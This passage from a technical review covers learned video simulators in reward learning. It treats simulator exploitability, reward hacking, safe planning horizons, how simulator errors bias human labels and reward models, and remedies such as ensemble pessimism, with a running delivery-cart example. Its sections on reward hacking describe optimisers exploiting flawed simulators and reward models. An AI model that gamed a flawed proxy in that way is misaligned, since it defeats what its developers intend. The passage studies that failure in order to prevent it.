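The reassuring half of this result assumes fresh noise at every step, but a trained reward model gives the same wrong score each time the agent returns to the same state. Random mistakes in the labels can therefore become a bias in the reward model, unless there are enough labels near that state for the mistakes to cancel out. The proof also uses runs in the true environment, so it doesn't cover errors in the simulator's dynamics.

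### When the simulator reverses a preference

A bound on the error in return is stricter than many decisions need. In the example of the cart's two routes, a simulator with a large error in the fall rate can still rank the routes correctly, while one with a small error can rank them wrongly.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) bases its definition of model exploitation on ranking. Let J(π) be a policy's real return and J̃(π) its return in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable, for a given reward and set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

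J(π) > J(π′) and J̃(π′) > J̃(π)

This is a property of the simulator and the set of policies, so it can hold even if no optimiser has found the reversed pair. However, optimisers often do find such errors when training policies in learned simulators.

The main theorem applies to rich sets of policies, meaning sets that contain some policy together with every small variation in its action probabilities. Unless a simulator ranks such a set correctly or assigns every policy in it the same value, it reverses at least one pair, ranking the worse policy above the better one. A simplified simulator therefore cannot treat some policies of different value as equally good, while still distinguishing others, without also reversing a pair.

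The proof uses small changes to a policy. If a change raises the return in reality but lowers it in the simulator, the policies before and after the change form a reversed pair. Such changes are absent only if, at every policy in the set, the return rises fastest in the same direction in reality and in the simulator. In that case, the two rankings are identical.

Suppose the cart makes one delivery past ledge A and one past ledge B, and each ledge has a true fall rate of 0.05. At either ledge, taking the edge instead of the inner route lowers the reward by 1.5 on average. The simulator uses the correct fall rate for B but 0.5 for A, so in simulation, taking the edge at A lowers the reward by 51 on average.

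| Policy | Real return | Return in the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Edge at A one time in ten, never at B | 11.85 | 6.9 |
| Never at A, edge at B every time | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The simulator ranks these two policies in the wrong order, even though its only error is to overestimate the danger at one ledge. It still identifies the best policy, which is to take the inner route both times. A simulator can therefore be exploitable, in the sense that it misranks two policies, and still be good enough for planning.

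The theorem also applies to policies within any fixed distance of the best return, and to policies that nearly always take the same action in each state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* presents this as a reason not to dismiss reversals as a quirk of bad or random policies. But if two policies are both within 0.1 of the best real return, choosing the worse one lowers the real return by at most 0.1. How dangerous a reversal is depends on its size, which this theorem doesn't limit.

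### Reward hacking and model exploitation

The definition is adapted from one for reward functions. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) define reward hacking as optimising an imperfect substitute for the true reward in a way that leads to poor results by the true reward. They call the substitute unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the true expected return. They prove that a developer usually cannot get an unhackable reward by leaving out some terms or ignoring fine distinctions. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random), a substitute that is not constant is unhackable only if it ranks policies as the true reward does.

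Their result is more encouraging for finite sets of policies, since a useful unhackable substitute exists for nearly any such set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a small missing condition to their theorem and finds that the theorem does not carry over to simulators. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, but it depends on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way. Rewards can also take any value, while probabilities must be non-negative and sum to 1.

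The counterexample is less alarming than it sounds. It has two states and three policies, and it lacks a useful but imperfect simulator that avoids reversals only because every possible simulator ranks the three policies correctly. A developer comparing a handful of finished policies may therefore be safe from reversals, but no known simple condition guarantees it.

Whenever a wrong simulator reverses the ranking of two policies, some wrong reward function would produce the same reversal under the true dynamics. If an agent prefers the edge route, a developer can't determine from that preference alone whether the simulator omits the falls or the reward model penalizes them too little.

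*Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues that the definition of an unhackable reward is too restrictive, and that a good definition needs a threshold, so that hacking occurs only if the true reward falls below it. A threshold would also suit simulators. A developer could set it at the return that careful human operators already achieve, and ignore reversals among policies that all do better.

### The safe horizon

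*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also introduces a tolerance, though it applies to the size of the disagreement. A simulator is ε-exploitable if it reverses some pair of policies and both the real difference and the simulated difference are greater than ε. Combining this with Lobel and Parr's bound gives a safe horizon. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a total variation error of at most δ, no pair is ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is at most

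H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, √400 = 20 and the safe horizon is 22/2 = 11 steps. A simpler and slightly stricter rule is to keep the horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 steps here. Under either rule, a horizon ten times as long needs a simulator about a hundred times as accurate.

A tolerance of 1 is generous when rewards run from 0 to 1. The cart's rewards run from −100 to 10, so a tolerance of 1 in its original units becomes 1/110 after rescaling to the 0-to-1 range. The last column of the table shows the effect.

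| Total variation error δ | Safe horizon, rewards 0 to 1, tolerance 1 | Safe horizon, rewards −100 to 10, tolerance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 1.6 |
| 0.001 | 33 | 3.6 |
| 0.0001 | 101 | 10 |

With a simulator error of one percentage point, the cart can hardly plan beyond its next action. Even with an error of 1 in 10,000, it can plan only ten steps ahead, which is one second at a tenth of a second per step.

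Part of the steep growth comes from keeping the tolerance fixed while the return grows. If a developer instead tolerates an error of 10 per cent of the largest possible return, the same bound allows 12 steps at δ = 0.01 and 112 at δ = 0.001, so the horizon grows in proportion to accuracy. Letting the tolerance grow with the return is reasonable for apples collected over a long run, but it makes less sense for falls, because a longer run doesn't make more falls acceptable.

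The definition of ε-exploitability does not cover reversals in which the worse policy scores only slightly higher in the simulator, however much worse it really is. Within the safe horizon, the real and simulated differences in a reversal add up to at most 2ε, so the policy that scores highest in the simulator is at most 2ε worse in reality than the best policy.

### Using the bounds in practice

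Nobody can measure δ for a video simulator, because it is the largest error over all states and actions, including those that no recording contains. Even bounding the rate of a single well-defined event can take many trials. A developer needs about 300 edge trips without a fall to be 95 per cent confident that the fall rate is below 0.01, and about 30,000 to be as confident that it is below 0.0001. The average error on held-out recordings is not a substitute for δ, since the largest errors are likely to be where recordings are scarce.

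Total variation distance is also a poor measure for images. If a simulator makes every frame one grey level brighter, its frames may never match the real ones exactly. The distance is then 1, the maximum, even though the fault affects no decision. A developer could instead apply the bounds to a short list of variables, such as the cart's position and whether it has fallen, but only if those variables contain everything needed to predict what happens next.

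The theorems about exploitation assume finitely many states and actions and an agent that observes the state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* leaves continuous and partly observed worlds for later work. Timor and colleagues allow continuous states but assume deterministic dynamics, which cannot represent a ledge that gives way 5 times in 100 unless the state includes whatever makes it give way.

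A simulator that fails these tests may still be good enough. Rahtz and colleagues' agent had an effective horizon of 100 steps, and at a tolerance of 1 the safe-horizon formula limits the error to about 1 in 10,000. Apples flickered in their simulator, so its error was surely much larger, but the agent still collected two apples out of three. The bounds are more useful for identifying which changes would help most, such as a shorter horizon, a policy that reacts less sharply, or a narrower range of rewards, than for deciding whether a simulator is good enough. For a finished policy, measuring the exploitability gap directly is more informative.

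For reward learning, the safe horizon has one advantage over value equivalence. Since δ does not depend on the reward, a simulator that met the requirement would meet it for every reward in the stated range, including one that people settle on later. But the comparison between reality and the simulator uses the same correct reward for both. Timor and colleagues allow for a wrong reward model, and their bound adds its error to the simulator's as if a developer could reduce each separately. That may be impossible when people label clips from the simulator, because they cannot label an outcome that the clips never show.

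## How simulator errors enter human labels and the reward model

People who label generated clips can judge only what the clips show. If a clip misrepresents what would really happen, a careful rater will give a label that fits the clip but not reality, and the reward model will learn that mistake. The table lists the main kinds of error, what a reviewer might notice, and whether labelling more clips from the same simulator would help.

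| Error in the clips | What a reviewer might notice | Do more labels help? |
|---|---|---|
| A hazard never appears | Nothing in any single clip, but few or no hazards across all of them | Only if the simulator can generate the hazard |
| Harm looks harmless, or the reverse | Impossible physics, if the reviewer knows the place | No |
| The outcome ignores the action | Different commands lead to the same clip | No |
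| Objects vanish or change | Flicker, or things missing after a turn | Very little |
| The reward model relies on a visual artefact | Its score changes when a real frame replaces the generated copy | Only labels on real frames |
| The clip is too unclear to judge | Blur, skipped questions, disagreement between raters | Yes, unless the blur is concentrated around the hazard |
| Texture or background is wrong | An obvious difference that affects no label | No need |

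### Hazards that never appear

Suppose the simulator gives the cart's edge route a fall rate of 0.005 per trip when the true rate is 0.05, and people label clips of 200 generated trips along that route. The chance that none of the clips shows a fall is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.37. At the true rate, it would be about 1 in 28,500.

All 200 labels can then be correct, but a reward model trained without any examples of falls may well score a fall at 0, the same as an uneventful frame. The next table shows what the edge route appears to be worth in each case. The inner route is worth 6.

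| Fall rate in the simulator | Fall scored −100 | Fall scored 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 9.45 | 9.95 |
| 0.05 (the true rate) | 4.5 | 9.5 |

The cart takes the inner route only if the simulator's fall rate and the reward model's score for a fall are both right. Correcting the simulator is enough to change the decision if the reward model is already right. But if the reward model scores a fall at 0, the edge route still looks better under the true dynamics, so the error remains after the simulator that caused it is replaced. A developer who replaces a simulator therefore also needs new clips and new labels.

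More labels help if the simulator can generate a fall at all. At a modelled fall rate of 0.005, about 600 clips give a 95 per cent chance of including at least one fall, but one example is unlikely to be enough. When Rahtz and colleagues tried simple good, neutral and unsafe labels in place of reward curves, only about 10 of their 500 random clips showed the agent eating an apple, and the resulting agent could barely eat one apple consistently. For a 95 per cent chance of at least ten falls, the cart's raters would need about 3,100 clips, compared with about 310 if the simulator had the correct fall rate. Labelling 3,100 clips would take about 50 hours at the pace of the contractor who drew 500 reward curves in eight hours.

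Developers can also increase the share of rare hazards in the training data. Rahtz and colleagues drew about 30 per cent of each training batch from frames that people had marked as close to a hazard, however few such frames there were. Reddy and colleagues' simulator for Car Racing describes the next state as a weighted mixture of five possibilities. In one version of their search for clips, the optimiser could change the weights, with a penalty for departing from the predicted ones. A similar search could generate the cart's fall directly instead of waiting for a 1-in-200 event. Neither method works if the simulator gives the fall zero probability. In that case, labels on the approach to the hazard are the only protection, as in the experiment without recorded falls.

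### Wrong outcomes

A simulator can also show the dangerous moment but get the consequence wrong. Suppose a real cart always falls once a wheel crosses the edge, but the simulated cart recovers and completes its delivery nine times in ten. Raters give 10 to a clip that ends in a delivery and −100 to one that ends in a fall, and the reward model learns to predict this score from the frame in which the wheel crosses. It learns the average, 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, when the correct score is −100. Labelling more clips from the same simulator makes the estimate of −1 more precise but does not correct the bias.

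A rater who knows the cart might notice it balancing on air and could score the clip by what would really have happened. Raters are less able to correct for subtler errors, such as the wrong amount of wheel grip on a wet ledge, because they may know the true grip no better than the simulator's developers do.

Errors in the other direction can also be unsafe. If the simulator wrongly shows the cart falling on 5 in 100 inner trips, a reward model that scores trips by their route would value the inner route at 0.95 × 6 − 0.05 × 100 = 0.7. The edge route, correctly valued at 4.5, would then score higher.

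When a simulator's predicted outcomes don't depend on the action, the harm depends on the reward model's inputs. Suppose operators always braked near the drop, and the simulator learned to slow the cart there whatever the command. Raters see the cart stop gently and approve. A reward model that scores only the state learns that a cart standing still near the edge is acceptable, which may well be true. A reward model that also takes the action as input can learn that full throttle near the edge is acceptable, because the simulated cart stops even at full throttle.

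The reward models in ReQueST and DROPJ can both depend on the action. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) uses rewards that depend only on the state, because how good an action is depends on the dynamics. State-only rewards seem a sensible default when the simulator may respond to actions incorrectly, although they rule out rewarding some things people care about, such as smooth steering.

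Showing raters the action can hide a simulator's failure to respond to it. When Kazantzidis and colleagues collected good, neutral and unsafe labels, the screen displayed the steering, throttle and brake next to each image. The generated images did not show the road's individual tiles clearly, so the rater used the throttle, along with clues such as an approaching turn, to judge whether the car had reached a new tile. If a simulator ignored the throttle, labels made this way would reflect what the throttle should have done.

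### Vanishing objects and unreadable clips

Rahtz and colleagues gave their contractors rules for labeling the flickering apples. If a contractor was unsure about an apple that was partly missing or see-through, it counted as absent. The score went to 0 once an apple disappeared, and an apple that came back counted as a new one. These rules keep the labels consistent with the frames, so a reward model could in principle score every frame correctly. The predicted return would still jump whenever an apple flickered, and collecting more labels cannot stop the flickering.

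Flicker could also have triggered the hand-written bonus for eating an apple, because an apple that flickers out at close range causes the same sudden drop in predicted reward as an eaten one.

Treating a faint apple as absent does little harm, but applying the same rule to hazards would train the reward model to ignore any that are hard to see. It is therefore safer to have raters mark a partly rendered hazard as unsafe.

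Contractors were told to give a score of 0 to video too blurred to follow, the same as for a frame with no apple in view. An unreadable clip therefore counted as harmless. Suppose the cart's raters follow this rule, and 40 per cent of the generated falls are unreadable. If the reward model can't distinguish the blurred falls from the clear ones, it learns an average score of −60 for a fall. The edge route is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 60 = 6.5, and the cart takes it. If raters skip the unreadable clips instead, the score stays at −100, as long as enough readable falls remain.

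Kazantzidis and colleagues let people skip questions, which meant that more questions were needed. The basic version of their game took 500 questions, the version with potholes 1,000, and the version with potholes and other cars 1,500, partly because people had to skip more clips that the simulator had garbled. Skipping can also remove the most important examples, since a simulator is likely to be least clear where recordings are scarce. When two people were shown the same pairs of clips, they disagreed about whether to skip 10 per cent of the pairs that included an unsafe clip and 6 per cent of the rest, though chance could explain that difference.

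The two raters also treated the boundary between road and grass differently. The second mostly accepted borderline clips as safe, while the first marked them as unsafe or skipped them. The agent trained on the second rater's answers drove near the boundary slightly more often, though it never touched the grass in the test.

Software can catch some rating mistakes. Kazantzidis and colleagues trained several reward models on verified answers. They asked the rater to look again when a new answer differed from the models' predictions, or when those predictions differed from one another. In a preliminary test, this method easily identified clear oversights. It would not catch a fault that appears in every clip, because the verified answers would contain it too.

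### From generated frames to real ones

A reward model can use any feature that predicts the labels, including simulator artifacts. Suppose there are few recordings near a drop, so the simulator blurs frames there, and people correctly label those frames as unsafe. Blur then predicts danger almost perfectly. A camera image of the same place is sharp, so the reward model may score it as safe. Testing on held-out generated clips would not reveal the problem, and labelling more of them would reinforce it. Labels on real frames taken near the drop would help, because those frames are sharp and unsafe.

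The effect of this shift depends on which frames the reward model scores. Rahtz and colleagues' reward model scored only generated frames, even at deployment. The shift would matter if a developer used the same reward model to trigger an alarm from a live camera or to score real recordings for training a policy. Replacing the simulator with a sharper one could cause the same problem, even though every frame would still be generated.

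DROPJ's reward model scores the latent state and the simulator's memory, not the decoded images that raters see, so it can't use flaws added by the decoder as cues. The disadvantage is that raters and the reward model work from different information. If the decoder draws solid floor where the latent state encodes a drop, the rater labels the floor and the reward model attaches that label to the drop.

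Even a reward model free of artefacts can rely on superficial cues. DROPJ's apparently relied on the colours of road and grass. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest adding artificial variation in texture, lighting and colour to the recordings from the start, and Rahtz and colleagues randomised the colours of the walls and floor in their arena. Both methods help only with variations that someone anticipated.

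People could label real footage instead. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) introduces OPRL, which collects preferences between segments of recorded behaviour and then trains a policy without further interaction with the environment. Real footage contains no artefacts or impossible outcomes, but raters won't see any falls either if the operators were careful.

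If all the labelled clips of safe trips are real and all the clips of accidents are generated, the reward model can separate them by detecting the simulator's artefacts. To prevent this, the training set also needs generated clips of safe trips and, if people can record them without risk, real frames of the approach to the edge.

### Errors that do no harm

Simulator errors such as a wrong floor texture, a wrong background, or a delivery that arrives half a second late do no harm if neither the raters nor the reward model use those details. A generated clip also does not need to match any real place. For example, a reward model can learn that a car should stay on the road from a clip of a bend that exists on no real track.

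When people score falls and deliveries separately, the wrong fall rate can be harmless at this stage, or even useful. People need to see enough examples of each event to learn how bad it is, but the events don't have to occur at their real frequency. If half of all simulated edge trips ended in a fall, 200 clips of them would contain about 100 falls to label. That simulator would be useless for choosing a route, because the planner later needs the right frequency. If people instead judge a whole route by a sample of its trips, the wrong rate distorts their judgement.

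DROPJ drove fairly safely with a simulator trained on 25 recordings, which suggests that a learned reward can tolerate a good deal of simulator error. However, Kazantzidis and colleagues measured the driving, not the accuracy of the reward model. Its accuracy on generated clips would be hard to measure because, as they point out, the game's own reward function does not apply to states that exist only in the simulator. Human judgements are therefore the only standard for those clips.

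### How many extra labels a worse simulator costs

*Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) analyses a system in which reward learning needs more labels when the simulator is poor. The method, Sim-OPRL, trains several dynamics models on recordings and several reward models on the preferences collected so far. For each reward model, it finds a policy that does well in the simulator, with a penalty for going where the dynamics models disagree. It then generates clips from these policies and asks people to compare the pair whose ranking is most uncertain. It penalises the final policy for uncertainty about both the dynamics and the reward.

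Their bound on the final policy's loss is the sum of a term for the dynamics and a term for the reward. Let ε be the loss the developer will accept, and ε_T the loss that would remain, because of the limited recordings, even if the reward were known exactly. The number of preferences needed is then on the order of

log(1/δ) / (ε − ε_T)²

where δ is the accepted chance of failure. Suppose the developer accepts a loss of 20 points on a scale of 100. If the simulator alone accounts for 10 of them, the formula calls for 4 times as many labels as a perfect simulator would need. If it accounts for 18, the factor is 100. If it accounts for all 20, the formula no longer gives any number of labels that would be enough.

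In experiments in a small artificial environment, learning from fewer recordings again required many more preferences. Labelling recorded clips did not avoid this problem, because the policy still had to be trained in the learned model. Across five tasks, Sim-OPRL needed fewer preferences than OPRL to come within 20 points of the best policy. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, it needed 225 preferences, while the version of OPRL that picks the most uncertain pairs needed 642. A method that could try actions in the real environment needed only 75.

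The analysis assumes that raters' answers depend on the true reward of the behaviour in the clip. It therefore covers a simulator that gets probabilities wrong, but not one whose pictures mislead raters. The penalty for uncertain dynamics also steers the questions away from poorly recorded places, where unlabelled hazards are likely. Avoiding these places is reasonable while the final policy avoids them too. If a developer later reuses the reward model with a better simulator and removes the penalty, the policy may go to places that raters were never asked about.

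### Rewards inferred from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a person's behaviour. This requires a model of what the person's actions lead to, and if that model is wrong, the inferred reward can be wrong too.

Viano and colleagues give an example with three states. From the start, one action leads to a good state worth 1 per step and the other to a bad state worth −1, and the agent stays where it lands. The expert always chooses the good action, but in the expert's world that action fails, say, 5 per cent of the time and leads to the bad state. The learner's model has no such failures. The learner uses a standard method that looks for the most random policy that visits each state as often as the expert did. It can only match the expert's accidental visits to the bad state by choosing the bad action 5 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.9,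 its return in its own world is 8.1 instead of 9.

They also prove a general bound. The loss is at most

γ R_max d / (1 − γ)²

where R_max is the largest reward in absolute size and d is the largest difference between the two sets of transition probabilities, added up over all next states. If the learner first trains a simulator of the expert's world and then imitates the expert inside it, the bound shows how accurate the simulator has to be. In the three-state example d is 0.1, so the bound allows a loss of 9, ten times the actual loss of 0.9. As with the simulation lemma, the square of the horizon makes it pessimistic.

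One remedy is a robust method that trains the learner against an imaginary opponent who sometimes takes over and makes the worst possible move. In the example, an opponent who takes over 5 per cent of the time accounts for all the accidents, and the loss disappears. In grid-world tests, the standard method got worse as the two worlds grew further apart, while the robust method stayed close to the ideal. The robust method did slightly worse than the standard one when the mismatch was small. It also requires the developer to have a rough idea of the mismatch to decide how often the opponent should take over.

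Wrong dynamics can also make the inferred reward too cautious. Suppose the cart's operators know that 5 in 100 edge trips end in a fall, so they always take the inner route. To explain this choice, a learner whose simulator has a fall rate of 5 in 1,000 must infer a penalty of at least 790 for a fall, when the true penalty is 100. As long as the cart plans with the same simulator, the two errors cancel and it takes the inner route. But at another ledge, where the true fall rate is 5 in 1,000, the cart would avoid an edge route that is worth 9.45.

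Demonstrations also reveal less than labels do about how much a person values each outcome. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) builds on earlier proofs that, under two common models of noisily rational behaviour, demonstrations can't distinguish rewards that give every action the same average under the assumed dynamics. If the assumed fall rate is 0.01, a reward of 10 for a delivery and −100 for a fall averages 8.9, the same as a reward of 8.9 for either outcome. Both explain a demonstration equally well, but at the true rate of 0.05 the edge route is worth 4.5 under the first and 8.9 under the second. Labels can easily distinguish these two rewards if raters see a fall and a delivery in separate clips.

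The model of how people choose is usually wrong too. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the standard models are well known not to fit most applications. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in such a model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. They measure error in the inferred reward by how differently it and the true reward rank policies, since rewards with very different numbers can still lead to the same behaviour.

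Even a perfect simulator would not be enough if the person's beliefs about the dynamics were mistaken. An operator who believes that only 1 edge trip in 100 ends in a fall will take the edge route, even if they assign a penalty of 100 to a fall. A learner that models the operator as knowing the true rate will infer that the penalty is at most 70, and the cart will then take the edge route as well. Some methods try to infer the demonstrator's dynamics first, but Viano and colleagues note that such estimates are never exact. Behaviour alone may also not be enough, because an operator who underestimates the risk and one who doesn't mind falls can make the same choices. Asking operators how often they think the cart falls would help distinguish the two.

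## How optimisation exploits simulator errors, and whether uncertainty estimates give warning

Once people have labelled the clips, an optimiser searches the simulator for the behaviour the reward model scores highest. It tends to pick behaviour that the simulator or the reward model overrates, so a simulator can be accurate on average but badly wrong about the policy the developer ends up using.

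### Why the winner is usually overrated

Suppose the cart can choose among 100 routes, each really worth 6, and the simulator's estimate for each is off by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimates are right on average, but the optimiser picks the route with the most favourable error, whose estimate will typically be about 8.5. With 10,000 routes, that estimate will be nearly 9.9, although the simulator is no less accurate. The choice does no harm here because the routes are equally good, but when routes differ, the same selection can make the optimiser choose a bad route over a good one.

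The reward model makes errors too. If they are as large as the simulator's and independent of them, the best of 100 estimates rises to about 9.5, and each model contributes about 1.8 of the excess. Each model makes a favourable error of that size on about 1 route in 26, so a developer who checked the winning route in one model at a time would find nothing unusual.

A learned simulator and a learned reward model can also fail together, even when each would be safe if the other were perfect. Suppose a sharp turn near the edge makes the simulator generate a smeared frame, and the reward model, which has had no labels on such frames, scores it at 20. Correcting either error would remove the high score, but together they make turning sharply towards the drop look better than any delivery.

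Lukas's *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions* summarises a mathematical analysis of the reward model's half of the problem. The analysis is about which training data ensure that the best policy under a learned reward has provably low regret, meaning that it does almost as well as the truly best policy.

### Success that happens only in the simulator

Several groups have encountered the problem while training vision-language-action models to control robot arms. These networks turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Developers first train them to imitate demonstrations, then improve them by trial and error inside a video simulator, where another learned component scores the generated frames as success or failure. Both the dynamics and the reward are therefore learned, although this reward is much simpler than one learned from human judgements.

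Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, call a mismatch between the generated outcome and the real one a hallucination, such as when a grasp works in the simulator but fails on the robot. They say this happens because the simulator takes its own frames as input, so small errors grow, and because the improving policy chooses actions less and less like the recorded ones. They tested their policies in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulation of table-top tasks that stands in for reality. During training, success in the learned simulator could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind.

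They use two main remedies. Some rollouts start from recorded frames just before the point where the policy usually fails, so the simulator does not have to predict the earlier steps. Midway through training, they run the improved policy in the test environment and retrain the simulator on the results. The table gives the average success rate over two groups of tasks. The starting policy succeeded 50.0 per cent of the time.

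| Runs used to train the simulator | Restarts near failures | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 by the original policy | Yes | 75.8% |
| 2,500 by the original policy | Yes | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the original policy, 1,000 by the improved one | No | 79.7% |
| 1,500 by the original policy, 1,000 by the improved one | Yes | 82.5% |

A thousand extra runs by the original policy added 1.7 points, while a thousand by the improved policy added 6.7. The improved policy's runs corrected the simulator in the situations that optimisation had led the policy into.

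Across all four groups of tasks, the full method raised success from 40.5 to 69.5 per cent. Ordinary trial and error with the same 2,500 runs reached 44.6 per cent. WMPO, an earlier method that trains in a fixed simulator, reached 50.9 per cent but did not improve success on the longest tasks. On a real Franka arm, success over 90 attempts rose from 51.1 to 80.0 per cent. On a noisier arm, it rose from 15.5 to 28.9 per cent.

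A failure in these tasks is a dropped banana or a drawer left shut, so the researchers could let the policy fail freely. Retraining on the improved policy's own runs is harder to recommend for the cart. If the policy has learned to exploit a hazard missing from the simulator, collecting those runs means sending a real cart along the ledge. Restarts are less demanding because careful operators can record frames near the edge, but the simulator must still predict what happens next.

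### How often the simulator gets the outcome right

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, replayed recorded actions in their video simulator and compared the outcome in the generated frames with the real one. The two agreed in 88.5 per cent of cases over eight tasks, with 50 samples each. Their simulator also predicts the reward through an extra output trained together with the video. This prediction agreed with reality in 87.25 per cent of cases.

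Those averages are less reassuring when real success is rare. In one task, where a robot pushes a cube into a dustpan, the predicted reward was right 78 per cent of the time, and the original policy succeeded in 26.7 per cent of real attempts. If the simulator is equally likely to misjudge a failure and a success, about 44 per cent of the runs it rewards are really failures. After one round of training, the policy had learned to move in front of the cube, which the simulator modelled badly.

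Retraining the simulator on new runs raised the real success rate for pushing the cube from 26.7 to 40.0 per cent after the first round and to 53.3 per cent after the second. For placing a cup on a plate, the rate rose from 13.3 to 36.7 and then to 50.0 per cent. Each rate comes from 30 attempts. The improvement over both rounds is clear, but the second round's gain is only about one standard error on either task.

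Liu and colleagues deliberately included near misses in the recordings, in which a small error of position made the robot fail. When they left these out, agreement between generated and real outcomes fell from 90–92 per cent to 54–66 per cent on the three tasks they tested. The simulator learns from near misses where success ends and failure begins. For the cart, near misses would be trips on which a wheel comes close to the edge or goes slightly over it, and careful operators can supply only the first kind.

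Better agreement did not always make much difference to the policy. On one simulated task, a general vision-language model judged the generated outcomes correctly only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for the built-in reward. Yet training with a reward from a vision-language model still improved the policy from 73.9 to 88.0 per cent, not far below the 91.9 per cent it reached with the built-in reward. Errors matter when they favour some behaviour that the optimiser can find, and an average over recorded actions does not reveal whether they do.

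### Discounting bad predictions or repairing them

A developer could try to recognise hallucinated clips and give them less weight. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, compared generated clips of eight frames with the real frames that followed the same actions, using measures of depth, motion, image features and image quality. They then trained a network to predict the combined discrepancy, H, from the generated clip, the actions and two earlier frames. During policy training, they multiply each reward by

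1 − αH

where α sets the strength of the discount.

People had sorted 50 generated clips into 18 hallucinated and 32 sound ones. The network gave a randomly chosen hallucinated clip a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one 94 per cent of the time. A standard image-quality score, used as a warning of hallucination, picked out the hallucinated clip in such pairs only 31 per cent of the time, worse than chance, because the hallucinated clips tended to look better by this measure.

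The discount improved the policy modestly, raising average success in LIBERO from 60.9 to 63.7 per cent. At the default α of 0.3, success fell slightly in one of the three groups of tasks, though a stronger discount reversed that. On a real humanoid robot, the method succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for a version of WoVR and 27 for the original policy. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance.

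Multiplying rewards in this way works for robots whose reward is 1 or 0, but it would also be a mistake for the cart because it makes negative rewards milder. If α is 1 and H is 0.5 for every clip of a fall and 0 for every delivery, the fall counts as −50. The edge route is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7, so the cart takes it. Subtracting a penalty for unreliable predictions from the reward avoids this.

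Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose RENEW, a method for correcting the simulator's dynamics. People compare two clips, as in ordinary preference learning, but choose the more realistic one. The Bradley-Terry formula then uses the log-probability the simulator assigns to a clip's transitions in place of the clip's total reward. Training on these choices makes realistic transitions more probable in the simulator and unrealistic ones less probable. The comparisons come mainly from states where several copies of the simulator make different predictions.

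In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 such comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, compared with 93.2 per cent when the questions came from random states. In a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW's questions improved the simulator, while random ones made it worse. But all the answers came from a program that had access to the true dynamics. Comparisons are also an inefficient way to learn dynamics from scratch, since it took about a million to match 1,000 ordinary recorded transitions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction error and disagreement, but did not measure whether a policy trained afterwards exploited the simulator any less.

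This kind of repair suits errors that produce impossible-looking events, such as a cart passing through a wall. It can't do much about a wrong fall rate, because a trip is realistic whether or not it ends in a fall.

### Ensemble disagreement and pessimistic planning

The usual defence against model exploitation needs no extra labels. The developer trains several copies of the simulator, called an ensemble, starting each from different random weights and often giving each a different random resample of the same recordings. Where recordings are plentiful, the copies learn much the same thing. Where they are scarce, nothing forces the copies to agree. If K copies predict next states ŝ₁ to ŝ_K, and s̄ is their average, a simple measure of disagreement is

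u(s, a) = (1/K) Σ |ŝ_k − s̄|

Disagreement among copies of the model estimates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data. If every copy has learned that 5 in 100 edge trips end in a fall, the outcome of a trip is still uncertain, but more data will not remove that uncertainty because it comes from randomness in the world.

The two standard ways of using this uncertainty estimate, MOPO and MOReL, both date from 2020. MOPO multiplies the estimate u by a weight λ and subtracts the result from the predicted reward r, so the planner works with r − λu. MOReL ends a rollout when uncertainty passes a threshold. Both methods are called pessimistic because they treat unfamiliar behaviour as bad until there is evidence otherwise. Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that this limits the agent to what the recordings cover and so loses some of the benefit of having a simulator.

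Suppose the cart's simulator puts the fall rate at 0.01, which makes the edge route worth 8.9. A total penalty above 2.9 would send the cart along the inner route. If nobody has recorded the ledge, the copies' predictions about it probably differ, and the resulting penalty keeps the cart away. But if 20 edge trips were recorded and none ended in a fall, no resample of those trips contains a fall either, so every copy can predict that the ledge is safe. Even so, 20 trips without a fall are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a fall rate as high as 0.14.

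### Short lists of measurements and compressed images

Disagreement has worked well for simulators that predict a short list of physical measurements, such as joint angles and speeds. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that ends a rollout when the current prediction is too uncertain or when the uncertainty added up since the start passes a limit. Rollouts can then be long where the simulator is good and short elsewhere. With this method, a small unicycle robot learned to race after 11 minutes of real driving and substantially outperformed a conventional controller.

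A related method trains a filter that replaces any action likely to lead to a failure or to poorly known states. It reduced failures during learning by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that only keep the expected number of failures below a set limit. But it needs a definition of failure from the start, and in reward learning that definition has to come from people's labels. Frauenknecht and colleagues also assume that the network has enough capacity to learn the dynamics. If it doesn't, all the copies of the network could make the same mistake however much data they had.

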